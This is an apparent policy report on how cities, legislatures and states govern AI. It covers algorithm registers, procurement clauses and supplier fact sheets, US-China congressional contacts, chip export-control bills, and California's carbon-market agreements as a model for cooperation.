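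The GovAI Coalition began in San José, California, where city staff asked AI suppliers in 2023 about privacy and their use of data, and the suppliers were reluctant to answer. Other public agencies had the same problem, so San José called a meeting that November, and about 50 agencies attended, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Members commit to five aims, including holding suppliers accountable. The coalition grew to more than 150 agencies by March 2024 and more than 850 by August 2025. By April 2026 it had at least 900, including some in Canada, Britain and Spain, as Macasero reported in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*.

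San José's council voted that month to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit. Its board members will serve as individuals instead of formally representing their cities. This may help it raise money, but it also weakens its claim to speak for governments.

### Public registers of algorithms

In September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of the algorithms they use, probably the first in the world. *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) reports that Helsinki listed chatbots that recommended library books or answered questions about parking. Amsterdam listed software that checked parked cars, sorted residents' complaints and helped inspectors look for illegal holiday lets. Each entry was supposed to explain why the city used the algorithm, what data went into it, how the city prevented discrimination and how closely people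 supervised it.

When Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their algorithm registers, a city official said Amsterdam would extend its register to all its algorithms (Johnson, *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency*). But a year later, Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, found only eight entries in the two registers together, and none on welfare or law enforcement, where they thought AI did the most harm. Amsterdam had also removed two entries from its main page, including one on software that analysed how people walk. Cath and Jansen warned of "ethics theater", in which a harmless-looking list makes the public think someone is supervising the dangerous systems.

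The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, and Amsterdam merged its own register into it on 1 January 2025. By 5 June 2026, 513 organisations had joined and published 1,450 descriptions of algorithms, according to Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Only 41 of the descriptions covered high-risk AI systems. Registration is voluntary, and cities decide for themselves which of their systems are high-risk.

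The digital rights group Bits of Freedom counted the entries of the ten largest Dutch cities for a report by Bagchi (2025), *AVG Onderzoek*. Comparing that count with the June 2026 figures shows that the register is filling up, but unevenly:

| City | Entries in Bagchi's 2025 count | Entries on 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | 69 |
| Utrecht | 41 | 45 |
| The Hague | 37 | 43 |
| Rotterdam | 18 | 28 |
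| Almere | 1 | 15 |
| Nijmegen | 0 | 4 |
| Breda | 0 | 2 |

Rotterdam's audit office identified at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms in the city, more than twice as many as Rotterdam has registered. Breda had no entries in the register in 2025, even though journalists had found that it used bulk data methods to search for fraud in poor neighbourhoods, knowing they had no legal basis. In March 2026 the Dutch data protection authority said it was concerned about the lack of progress in registering government algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026).

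Even a complete register would omit much of what an outside expert needs. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) note in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, a review of research on registers, that the Dutch standard has no separate field for training data. Nine cities in the Eurocities network helped develop a standard that has one, but cities don't have to use it. Peljto and colleagues also summarise a study by Nieuwenhuizen in which Dutch oversight bodies and campaign groups said the published information was of limited use to them. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of the algorithm's effect on fundamental rights. Bagchi had to request such assessments under the Dutch open-government law, and eight of the ten cities missed the legal deadline for replying.

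Registers seem to help the officials who fill them in more than they help the public. Nieuwenhuizen found that completing a register made civil servants ask whether a system had a legal basis and how they would manage its risks. She called it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise".

Amsterdam clearly influenced the national register. An interior ministry official called the city's experience an important inspiration, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). This counts as adoption by another government (level 5), although the practice is still not binding. Amsterdam probably affected the register's design more than the decision to create one. The Dutch parliament had asked for a national register, and in 2021 the government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of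 families of benefit fraud.

### From Amsterdam's contracts to the EU's model clauses

A contract gives a city more power over a supplier than a register does, because a court can enforce a contract. But *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) found in interviews with city employees that suppliers often bring their own standard terms. A city without its own terms may end up negotiating over the supplier's.

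Amsterdam developed standard clauses for buying algorithmic systems in 2018. Five years later Jeroen Naves, of the law firm Pels Rijcken, based a set of model clauses on them that any public body in the EU could attach to a contract. He wrote the model clauses for a community of public buyers that the European Commission supports. Naves (2023) acknowledges the Amsterdam clauses in *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence*. His draft is not an official EU document, although a Commission department helped review it, according to Eurocities' *AI Procurement Clauses Template*.

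Amsterdam supplied a starting text, but Naves also took much of the substance from the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Public buyers preparing for the Act would probably have wanted model clauses even without Amsterdam's text.

A city might buy software that chooses which flats to inspect for illegal holiday letting. Under the 2023 clauses for high-risk systems, the supplier must test the software before delivery and give the city a record of the risks it found. City staff must be able to interrupt the software with a "stop" button or something similar. If the software picks out a woman who has never let her flat, Article 13 obliges the supplier to help explain the result at the city's "first request". A supplier that has reason to think the software breaches the clauses must correct it immediately and tell the city.

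The GovAI Coalition's contract addendum contains a similar duty. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) reports that the supplier must explain how its system generates outputs, show that it manages bias effectively and keep an accurate fact sheet. Naves's Article 13 is more useful to the woman in the example because it covers individual results. Amsterdam and San José both joined the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, but that doesn't show that one copied the other. Many people want AI decisions explained, so the two cities could easily have written similar clauses independently.

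The EU clauses have weaknesses that a city's lawyers would need to fix. The supplier judges whether the risks that remain after its precautions are acceptable, although its judgement must be reasonable. The clauses also do not cover liability, so the compensation a city can claim depends on the rest of the contract.

The Public Buyers Community issued a revised version of the EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement on 5 March 2025, after the EU had adopted the AI Act. *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk systems, a lighter one for other AI, and a commentary. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the changes "really minor" and complains that the commentary gives buyers little help in fitting the clauses into a full contract. Wall, a lawyer, is more positive in *EU model contractual clauses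 for AI procurement* and thinks the clauses are rapidly becoming a reliable guide for contracts between private companies.

The buyers' community offered the clauses for voluntary use in pilot purchases. It is unclear how many signed contracts contain them, as no public count seems to exist. Amsterdam's text demonstrably shaped a European template, but the template itself is still at level 1. It reaches level 3 only in the contracts that include it, and people outside the buying organisations cannot easily find those contracts.

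### What suppliers disclosed to American cities

The coalition's most widely used tool is the AI FactSheet, a form that asks suppliers 23 open questions about topics such as training data, testing and intended use. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of suppliers use it, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers scored 39 completed forms on a scale of one to three for how much the suppliers disclosed, and interviewed 19 people who work for suppliers or public agencies.

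Suppliers were best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. But 22 forms got the lowest score for describing training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Performance results were missing from 21 forms, although 18 of these named a measure such as accuracy. One supplier claimed 90% accuracy from internal testing but did not describe the test.

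One reason was that the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable collection, so suppliers treat them partly as advertisements. Suppliers also worry that anything they tell a public agency will reach competitors through a freedom-of-information request. Many build their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and don't know what data it was trained on.

San José wanted the coalition to overcome suppliers' reluctance to disclose information, and the coalition has only partly succeeded. Suppliers now respond to a common set of questions, but they often leave the ones about data unanswered. Kuehnert and colleagues found the forms somewhat useful for starting a conversation. One supplier answered more openly because it trusted the agency not to use its answers against it. The researchers advise cities to add independent audits and trials, and advise the coalition not to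 certify products based on the forms alone. Their criticism is more credible because they volunteered with the coalition during the study.

The contract addendum could make a vague or false answer riskier for a vendor, since it makes an accurate fact sheet a legal duty. But an agency can join the coalition and use the form without putting the addendum in its contracts. Members had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts by August 2025, according to the GovAI Coalition, but that figure does not show how many included the addendum. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wants state governments to make fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing contracts.

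Polsky and Doty, one of whom worked for San José, argue that AI companies cannot sell a different product to every city, so shared purchasing terms could become a national or even global standard. This is plausible for small companies that sell mainly to local government, but much less so for frontier developers, because city contracts are a small part of their business.

### Why these rules rarely reach frontier models

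*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared 30 cases and found that American cities mostly use AI for everyday services. The cities' rules cover the harms such systems can cause, including discrimination, errors and breaches of privacy. Polsky and Doty describe a division of labour in which national governments lead on catastrophic risk.

Cities also tend to be too far down the supply chain to bind the developers of frontier models. If a city buys a chatbot from a local company that built it on a frontier model, the contract binds only the local company. That company can promise to protect residents' data, but it can't promise that the model's developer has tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Naves's clause on training data has the same problem, because it assumes the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data.

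A group of cities could go further and agree to buy only products built on models whose developers publish a safety framework and warn customers about serious incidents. This would add little for developers that already publish frameworks under California's law, but it could matter for those the law doesn't cover. None of the city networks appears to have adopted such a rule.

The closest thing to an agreement among cities on the frontier AI industry is a pact on how companies build and run data centres in cities. Forty mayors from around the world endorsed it in June 2026 (McDermott and Delgado, *40 mayors worldwide endorse a pact to shape data center development*). Cities often have real power over construction, but a developer that dislikes one city's conditions can build elsewhere, and the pact does not address what the AI models that run in the data centres can do.

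These networks also offer no obvious link between American and Chinese cities. The 19 new members that UN-Habitat named when the digital rights coalition reached 45 cities included Moscow but no Chinese city, and the foreign countries Macasero named as having GovAI members did not include China. Neither list is complete, so a Chinese city may have joined without being named. Chinese cities have sister-city ties with the United States, and Shanghai has a forum with Taipei, but these are arrangements between pairs of cities, outside the networks that share rules for buying AI.

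## Contacts between the US Congress and China's legislature

The US and Chinese national legislatures no longer have a working forum with each other. A handful of members of Congress visited China in 2025 and 2026, and others urged the Trump administration to talk to Beijing about AI, but neither legislature has made a commitment on AI safety as a result. Congress has affected AI relations with China much more through its laws, which have mostly restricted trade and investment.

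### How the two legislatures differ

Congress can defy a president. In January 2021 it enacted the annual defence bill over Trump's veto, with more than two-thirds of each chamber voting to override. It also controls federal spending and can summon officials to testify.

China's constitution calls the National People's Congress (NPC) the highest organ of state power, but the Communist Party leads it. The NPC has nearly 3,000 deputies, who meet in full for about a week each year, and a much smaller Standing Committee does most of the legislating. In July 2026 the committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, stressed the need to uphold the party's overall leadership over the work of people's congresses, according to Xinhua's *Top legislator stresses high-quality development of people's congress work* (2026). The full NPC is not known to have ever voted down a government bill. The Standing Committee has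 blocked at least one, a change to fuel taxes that fell one vote short in 1999, but it passed the change six months later.

American visitors can therefore promise to introduce a bill, hold a hearing or argue for an idea at home, but they can't promise that Congress will agree. NPC deputies can promise even less on their own, because party leaders and government ministries decide AI policy. Once those leaders have decided, though, the NPC can turn the decision into law with little risk of defeat. In October 2025 its Standing Committee amended China's cybersecurity law to call for closer monitoring of AI risks.

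Zhao is an important contact mainly because he also sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the seven men who lead the party. An American who talks to him about AI is therefore talking to the national leadership.

Both legislatures would have a formal role if the two governments negotiated a treaty on AI. The NPC's Standing Committee would have to ratify it, and there is little doubt that it would. The treaty would also need the approval of two-thirds of the US senators voting, which would be much less certain.

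### The exchange groups and how they lapsed

The House of Representatives and China's National People's Congress set up a formal exchange group in 1999, and the Senate did the same in 2004. Members were meant to meet regularly, alternating between the two countries, to discuss trade, Taiwan and other disputes.

Meetings became rarer in the 2010s as relations worsened, and the pandemic then stopped most travel. Neither side appears to have announced an end to the groups, so the exact date they lapsed is unclear. By September 2025 no House delegation had visited Beijing for six years, and the last group of senators had gone in 2023, according to Fortune's *U.S. lawmakers call for more military dialogue with China* (2025).

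A standing group would have some advantages over occasional visits. Its members would know their counterparts before a crisis and could follow up at each meeting on promises made at the last. But the old groups were most active when relations were fairly good, so they are weak evidence that a new one would keep meeting during a serious dispute.

The NPC still meets other countries' legislators. In October 2026 it hosted a forum in Tianjin for 66 current and former legislators from 52 countries, regions and international organisations, along with 27 Chinese deputies. Xinhua's *China's top legislator meets participants of legislators forum in Beijing* (2026) lists urban renewal and green development among the topics, but not AI safety. Two weeks later an NPC vice-chairman received the European Parliament's trade committee (Xinhua, *Senior Chinese legislator meets European Parliament trade committee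 delegation*, 2026). The NPC evidently has the staff and the willingness to host foreign legislators, so its thin contact with Congress probably has more to do with US-China relations.

### Visits by members of Congress since 2025

Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, led a four-member House delegation to Beijing and Shanghai in September 2025. The other members were the Democrats Ro Khanna and Chrissy Houlahan and the Republican Michael Baumgartner. Premier Li Qiang called the visit an "icebreaking trip", and the Americans pressed him for more dialogue between the two militaries. They also met the defence and foreign ministers, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and both Zhao and the vice-chairman of the NPC's foreign affairs committee.

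The visit fell within the 18 months when the two governments had no agreement to talk about AI, which is when a channel between legislators would have been most useful. But the delegation's closing statement, published in House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Leads Bipartisan Congressional Delegation to the People's Republic of China*, lists fentanyl, trade barriers, territorial disputes, critical minerals and Russia's war against Ukraine, and not AI. The members may have raised AI in private, but if so, they didn't consider it important enough to report. Smith said in Beijing that the two sides were "still talking past each other", according to The Irish Times' *‘We’re still talking past each other’* (2025).

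A year later, Trump's and Xi's governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The delegation had asked for something similar, but so had many others, and there is no sign that officials took the idea from Smith.

Lou Correa, a California Democrat, met He Lifeng in Beijing on 15 June 2026, a month after the two presidents had agreed to restart their AI dialogue. He Lifeng later led the Chinese side at the September talks in New York, so he was the right official for Correa to meet. It is unclear whether they discussed AI, because the public record of the meeting is essentially a photograph from China's state news agency with a one-sentence caption, published in Beijing Bulletin's *CHINA-BEIJING-HE LIFENG-U.S. REPRESENTATIVE-MEETING (CN)* (2026).

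Senator Steve Daines, a Montana Republican close to Trump, travelled to Hangzhou and Guangzhou in late August 2026, less than a month before Xi's visit to Washington. He toured leading universities and several technology companies, according to a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. Daines may have carried messages between the two presidents, in which case his trip would have supported executive diplomacy rather than provided an alternative to it.

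Smith's delegation is the only one of the three known to have met leaders of the NPC. The other recorded contacts were with Chinese ministers, companies and universities. Members of Congress who want to influence Chinese AI policy have good reason to seek out ministers, who have more say over it than NPC deputies do. But as a result, the two legislatures have barely discussed AI laws with each other, though both have the formal power to pass them.

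The contacts may matter more from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Smith is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee. As chair, he could put money for military crisis lines into a defence bill, whereas in 2025 he could only recommend them.

### The commission's trip in July 2026

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose members are not legislators, also went to China in 2026, and news reports sometimes called them a congressional delegation. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on how trade with China affects national security, and the party leaders in each chamber appoint its 12 members. Its annual report makes recommendations that Congress does not have to follow.

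The commission's July trip to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai was its first since 2019. The commissioners asked to meet Chinese officials, academics and leaders of the AI, biotechnology and robotics industries. The chairman, Randall Schriver, wanted to understand the relationship with China rather than "reset" it, according to *US party heads to China to examine national security implications* (2026).

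In China, the commissioners discussed AI with officials, think tanks and business representatives, but leading Chinese technology companies declined to meet them. The vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said afterwards that this was "itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). Analysts told Razdan that the refusals reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy.

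The companies also had their own reasons to stay away. The commission often recommends tighter restrictions on Chinese firms, and anything an engineer told it might end up in its next report. The trip coincided with American accusations that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had improperly used Anthropic's models. A month later, several technology companies hosted Daines. They may not have been the same companies, but this suggests that Chinese firms were avoiding this commission, or visitors they expected to be hostile, rather than everyone connected with Congress.

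The refusals hurt both sides. American legislators will rely more on intelligence reports and second-hand accounts to judge how Chinese laboratories test their models, and those sources may make the laboratories look more careless or more capable than they are. Kuiken wants to go back at least once a year, according to *US congressional group plans annual visits to China* (Li, 2026). Annual visits would give the commission the regular contact that the exchange groups lost, though its members still could not vote on legislation.

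### The Democrats' letter of September 2026

Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 18 September 2026. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led the group with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs. They argued that the two countries with the most capable AI had "no reliable means" of informing each other about risks or dealing with them jointly. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) describes their call for a sustained dialogue with four aims, including red lines and a crisis channel.

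Two days later Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By 26 September both governments had promised an incident channel and another round of talks. Judging only by the letter and the announcements, the Democrats might seem to have got much of what they asked for.

The dialogue can't have resulted from the letter. China announced it after the May summit, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reports that by 21 July five people familiar with the plans had told Reuters the talks would take place in September, and that four of them expected Bessent to lead the American side. On 5 September a White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for the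 middle of the month, but Reuters had already obtained parts of the agenda. The Democrats also knew about the coming meeting and asked the administration to raise AI there.

| What the Democrats wanted | What officials had planned or discussed before 18 September | What had happened by 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained dialogue | Agreed in May, in preparation by July | First session held, next one promised for November |
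| Standing crisis channel | Not in the published accounts of the agenda | Governments agreed to set up an incident channel |
| Shared standards and red lines | None reported | None agreed |
| Action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties | Bessent named this as an aim in May | Bessent hoped for later protocols |
| Dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers | An American idea that laboratories in both countries share information to prevent cyberattacks | None announced |

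The crisis channel is the only request the letter could plausibly have influenced. *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, the Jerusalem Post's version of the Reuters report of 5 September, describes plans to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks but does not mention a channel for incidents.

The timing still makes it unlikely that the letter influenced the proposal. Bessent spoke to reporters on the Sunday evening, after meeting He Lifeng, so officials would have had to read the letter on Friday, adopt the idea, clear it with other departments and put it to the Chinese within about 48 hours. Governments can move that fast in an emergency, but they had been preparing for this meeting for two months.

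The wording doesn't show whether the Democrats had any influence, either. They wanted a channel to "report anomalous events", while Bessent spoke of notification, and the final announcements referred to AI-related incidents. These are ordinary ways to describe an idea familiar from nuclear hotlines. Neither government credited the Democrats, though a Republican administration would have had little reason to do so six weeks before an election.

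The administration's plans could also have shaped the Democrats' letter. Legislators and their staff talk to officials, and they sometimes ask in public for something they have heard is coming. If the Democrats had heard about the channel, that would explain why their letter matched the outcome. They may also have been pressing for a channel in private for months, with the letter as the only public part of that effort. Public information is not enough to rule out either possibility.

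The letter is more fairly judged by the requests that officials had not already taken up. In September, the governments agreed no red lines for AI development and announced no dialogue between researchers. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues also called on Trump that month to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on the development, testing and use of frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*), but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

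The letter is therefore a level 1 statement with no demonstrated effect. It may still have slightly reduced the political risk of cooperation for the administration, since Democrats who have asked for a crisis channel will find it awkward to attack one. Meeks is also in line to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee in January, and could then call officials to testify about how the incident channel works.

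### What Congress has done by law

While Meeks and his colleagues were asking for dialogue, other members of Congress were trying to tighten controls on chips. On 23 September, during Xi's visit, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of handing China "the technology it needs to win the AI race". The White House replied that it had the most rigorous export controls in modern history, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Dialogue and tighter controls are compatible in principle, because a government can refuse to sell a rival its best chips and still warn it about a runaway model.

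The Commerce Department made most of the existing controls on AI chips, using powers that Congress granted in 2018. Congress has also legislated more directly, through the defence law of December 2025, which restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips and some other technologies. These are binding rules (level 3), and none of the visits or letters has produced any.

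Three more restrictions may soon follow. In early December 2026 congressional leaders were preparing to attach them to the next defence bill:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Require mechanisms that track where advanced chips are, and make exporters report chips that someone has diverted or tampered with |
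| MATCH Act | Press allied countries to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and apply American controls to their companies if they refuse |

The bills have support in both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the chip-tracking bill by 42 votes to 0 in March. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico report that this was his first endorsement of them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed before adding the bills to the package.

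The measures were still at level 2 on 5 December. Both chambers still had to pass the final defence bill, and Trump had to sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which is why sponsors often attach other legislation to it.

The Blackwell ban would change less in the short run than its supporters and critics sometimes imply, because the US government was already letting only the older H200 chip into China, case by case. The ban would mainly stop the president from later allowing exports of better chips.

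### Whether the restrictions obstruct cooperation

Beijing has complained about American technology controls in safety talks before, at Geneva in 2024. When Congress moved to add the three measures to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to leave export controls out of the talks and focus on shared technical problems, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems.

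The administration seems to agree that restrictions can hinder diplomacy. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions. Congress has less reason for such restraint because its members don't have to negotiate with He Lifeng.

Since 2011 Congress has repeatedly used a clause in its spending laws to bar NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China unless they meet special conditions. The science office, which helps shape American AI policy, can still talk to Chinese officials, and its director met China's science minister in early September 2026. But a joint safety project with China would face a legal obstacle that one with Britain would not.

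A law is also harder to trade away in negotiations than a Commerce Department rule. If Bessent wanted to offer China a limited number of Blackwell chips in exchange for outside inspections of its largest AI laboratories, the administration could license the sale under the present rules. After the ban, he would first have to persuade Congress to allow it.

Supporters of the controls respond that a negotiator constrained by Congress can refuse a bad deal more convincingly, and can warn that Congress will go further if the talks fail. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, argues that Congress should set export policy by law so that the administration and technology executives cannot trade it away. But leverage works only if China can gain something by giving way. Published accounts of the three bills mention no relief in return for safety commitments, so in their present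 form the bills would protect American technology without giving Beijing a reason to change its conduct.

The security case, which doesn't depend on bargaining, is that better chips allow a country to train stronger models, which its armed forces and hackers can use. Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. Roll Call notes that smugglers and middlemen have already moved advanced chips to China through third countries, and the tracking bill addresses that problem.

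Tighter chip controls could even make the United States more cautious. Sedensky (2026) reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that Trump resists calls to slow AI development because he thinks this would help China catch up. If the controls gave American laboratories a safer lead, this objection would be weaker, and the laboratories could use part of that lead for testing. They might not, however, because a government that believes it is ahead may prefer to extend its lead.

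The controls may also fail to achieve their aim. Chinese commentators say that further restrictions will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but some evidence supports them. Nvidia earned less than 1% of its data-centre revenue from H200 sales in China in the second quarter of 2026, and the company says the licences granted in May have attracted little interest. Sales could also be low because the licences are so recent. If China learns to do without American chips, Washington will lose its leverage and know much less about how much computing power Chinese laboratories have.

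The tracking bill is the one most likely to help a future agreement. Any deal to limit or inspect large AI training runs would require knowing where the chips are, and location reporting could provide some of that information. But if the United States imposes the requirement alone, it may make an agreement harder to reach. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected security risks in the chips it sold there, and Chinese buyers will have even less reason to trust hardware that reports its location to an American exporter. American industry groups similarly told Congress that the bill would reinforce the perception that American products "cannot be trusted", though most of their members would also like to sell more chips. Anthropic has reportedly not joined the campaign against the bills.

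So far the restrictions have not stopped the two governments from talking. Beijing condemned the three measures in July and sent He Lifeng to New York in September. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the same week the Commerce Department tightened chip rules again. It is harder to know what the talks would have achieved in a friendlier climate. The incident channel requires little of either side, so it could survive a trade dispute that would end a more demanding arrangement, such as inspections. There is no public example of China accepting an AI safety measure in order to obtain chips, so the argument that chip restrictions provide leverage is also untested.

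## California's climate agreements and the search for an AI equivalent with China

American states don't control chip exports, so they have little to bargain with in Beijing. They can still cooperate with foreign governments, as California has done on climate change. Its joint carbon market with the Canadian province of Quebec has run since January 2014, surviving Trump's first withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and a federal lawsuit. California has also signed climate memoranda with Chinese authorities, but these are not binding. There is no public record of an American state or city making either kind of arrangement with China on AI safety.

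### How California and Quebec linked their carbon markets

In a cap-and-trade programme, a government limits the total emissions of a group of companies and issues permits that add up to the limit. In California, the limit falls every year, and each permit covers one metric ton of greenhouse gas. Companies report their emissions and hand in a matching number of permits. A company that runs short must buy more or face penalties.

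California's legislature ordered emission cuts in 2006. The next year, the governors of California and other western states joined several Canadian premiers in the Western Climate Initiative, which published a common design for carbon markets in 2010. California's Air Resources Board relied substantially on that design for the programme it adopted in October 2011, according to the first ruling in *United States of America v. State of California* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2020). Quebec set up its own programme in December 2011. California's law came before the group, so the state would probably have limited emissions anyway, but the group clearly shaped how it did so.

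The two programmes were compatible but not identical. Quebec aimed to bring emissions 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, while California aimed only to return to the 1990 level. Before the programmes could be linked, California's governor had to find, among other things, that Quebec's requirements were at least as strict as California's. Jerry Brown made the required findings in April 2013, and the link took effect under a California regulation in January 2014.

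Suppose a cement plant in California emits 100,000 tons and holds 90,000 permits. It can buy 10,000 permits that Quebec issued and submit them to the Air Resources Board, which accepts them because California's own regulation requires it to. If the plant submits too few permits, California penalises it under California law.

The two governments also signed an agreement to consult each other and keep their programmes compatible, but it did not oblige either to pass or keep any rule. Between the link and 2020, California changed its regulations more than five times without consulting Quebec. Ontario joined the market in January 2018 and cancelled its programme that June without notice, although it had promised to try to give 12 months' warning. California and Quebec kept the market running, and California still accepted the permits Ontario had already issued.

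The agreement is therefore at level 1, and the domestic regulations that give it effect are at level 3. There is also plenty of evidence of compliance (level 4). In six years the partners held 21 joint auctions, which raised about $12 billion for California.

California is using the same method with Washington State, which signed an agreement with California and Quebec in June 2026. The signing did not itself link the markets, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California and Quebec sign agreement with Washington*. California's governor must again make findings about the new partner, and the board must then change its regulations. Washington's regulator expected the link could be complete in 2027, according to DLA Piper (2026).

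### Why the federal lawsuit failed

The Trump administration sued California in October 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Lawsuit Against State of California* said the state had "veered outside of its proper constitutional lane". The administration dropped a claim about foreign commerce and relied on three other constitutional limits on what states may do abroad.

The Treaty Clause forbids states to make any treaty. In March 2020 Judge William Shubb ruled that a carbon market agreement is not a "treaty" in this sense, because the term refers to weightier commitments such as military alliances, transfers of sovereignty or grants of general trading privileges. Federal lawyers had quoted a 2007 opinion in which the Supreme Court said that Massachusetts could not negotiate an emissions treaty with China or India. Shubb treated this as a passing remark because no such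 treaty had been at issue in that case.

Under the Compact Clause, a state needs the consent of Congress for any agreement with a foreign power. The Supreme Court applies the clause only to agreements that increase state power at the federal government's expense, because a literal reading would cover even a student exchange. Shubb looked for four usual signs of a compact: duties that depend on the other side acting too, a restriction to one region, a joint regulator, and a ban on either side changing or leaving the arrangement on its own. He found none of them. A non-profit company ran the auctions and tracked the permits, but it could not make policy. California also gained no new power, since it could already regulate pollution.

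The third claim, under the foreign affairs doctrine, was harder to dismiss. A state law fails if it conflicts with an express federal foreign policy, or if it goes beyond the traditional business of a state and intrudes on federal power over foreign affairs. In his July ruling, Shubb found that California had gone beyond a state's traditional business by creating an international carbon market meant to encourage other countries to act (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2020).

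California won because the federal government could not show that the state's carbon market intruded on its foreign policy. Trump had said he wanted a better deal than the Paris agreement, but Shubb held that wanting to negotiate did not yet amount to having a policy, and he found no evidence that the carbon market had obstructed any negotiation. He contrasted the case with that of a Massachusetts law against doing business with Burma, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2000. Congress had given the president control over sanctions on Burma, and Japan and the European Union had formally complained about the Massachusetts law.

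A lawyer who had filed briefs supporting California called the federal arguments "specious" in Legal Planet's *Trump Administration’s Court Challenge to California-Quebec Cap-and-Trade Agreement Again Rejected* (2020). That goes too far, because Shubb accepted part of the third argument. No higher court has ruled on the question, because the parties agreed to drop the federal appeal in April 2021, after Biden took office, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. California*. Another lawyer, writing on the legal news site JD Supra, thought Shubb was right but was not confident that the Supreme Court would agree. In April 2026, experts thought a possible new federal challenge was unlikely to succeed, according to Carbon Pulse's *Climate superfund suits potential “roadmap” for DOJ challenge to California ETS* (2026).

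An AI agreement with China would be harder to defend than California's climate agreement with Quebec. The federal government is negotiating with China on AI incidents, so a state that sent China its own warnings might give federal lawyers the concrete evidence of interference they lacked in 2020. A non-binding memorandum on common terms or forms would be much safer because it would resemble the many agreements states already have with foreign governments.

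### What the Chinese memoranda promised

Governor Gavin Newsom spent a week in China in October 2023 and signed five memoranda there, according to Governor of California's *What Governor Newsom’s Trip to China Accomplished* (2023). One was with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's national economic planner, and the others were with provinces and cities. The trade association website BOMA on the Frontline lists their subjects:

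| Chinese partner | Subjects |
|---|---|
| NDRC | Cutting emissions in important sectors, clean energy |
| Guangdong | Emissions from power and industry, carbon markets, methane |
| Jiangsu | Offshore wind, biodiversity |
| Beijing | Cutting emissions, adapting to climate change after floods |
| Shanghai | Cleaner shipping and transport |

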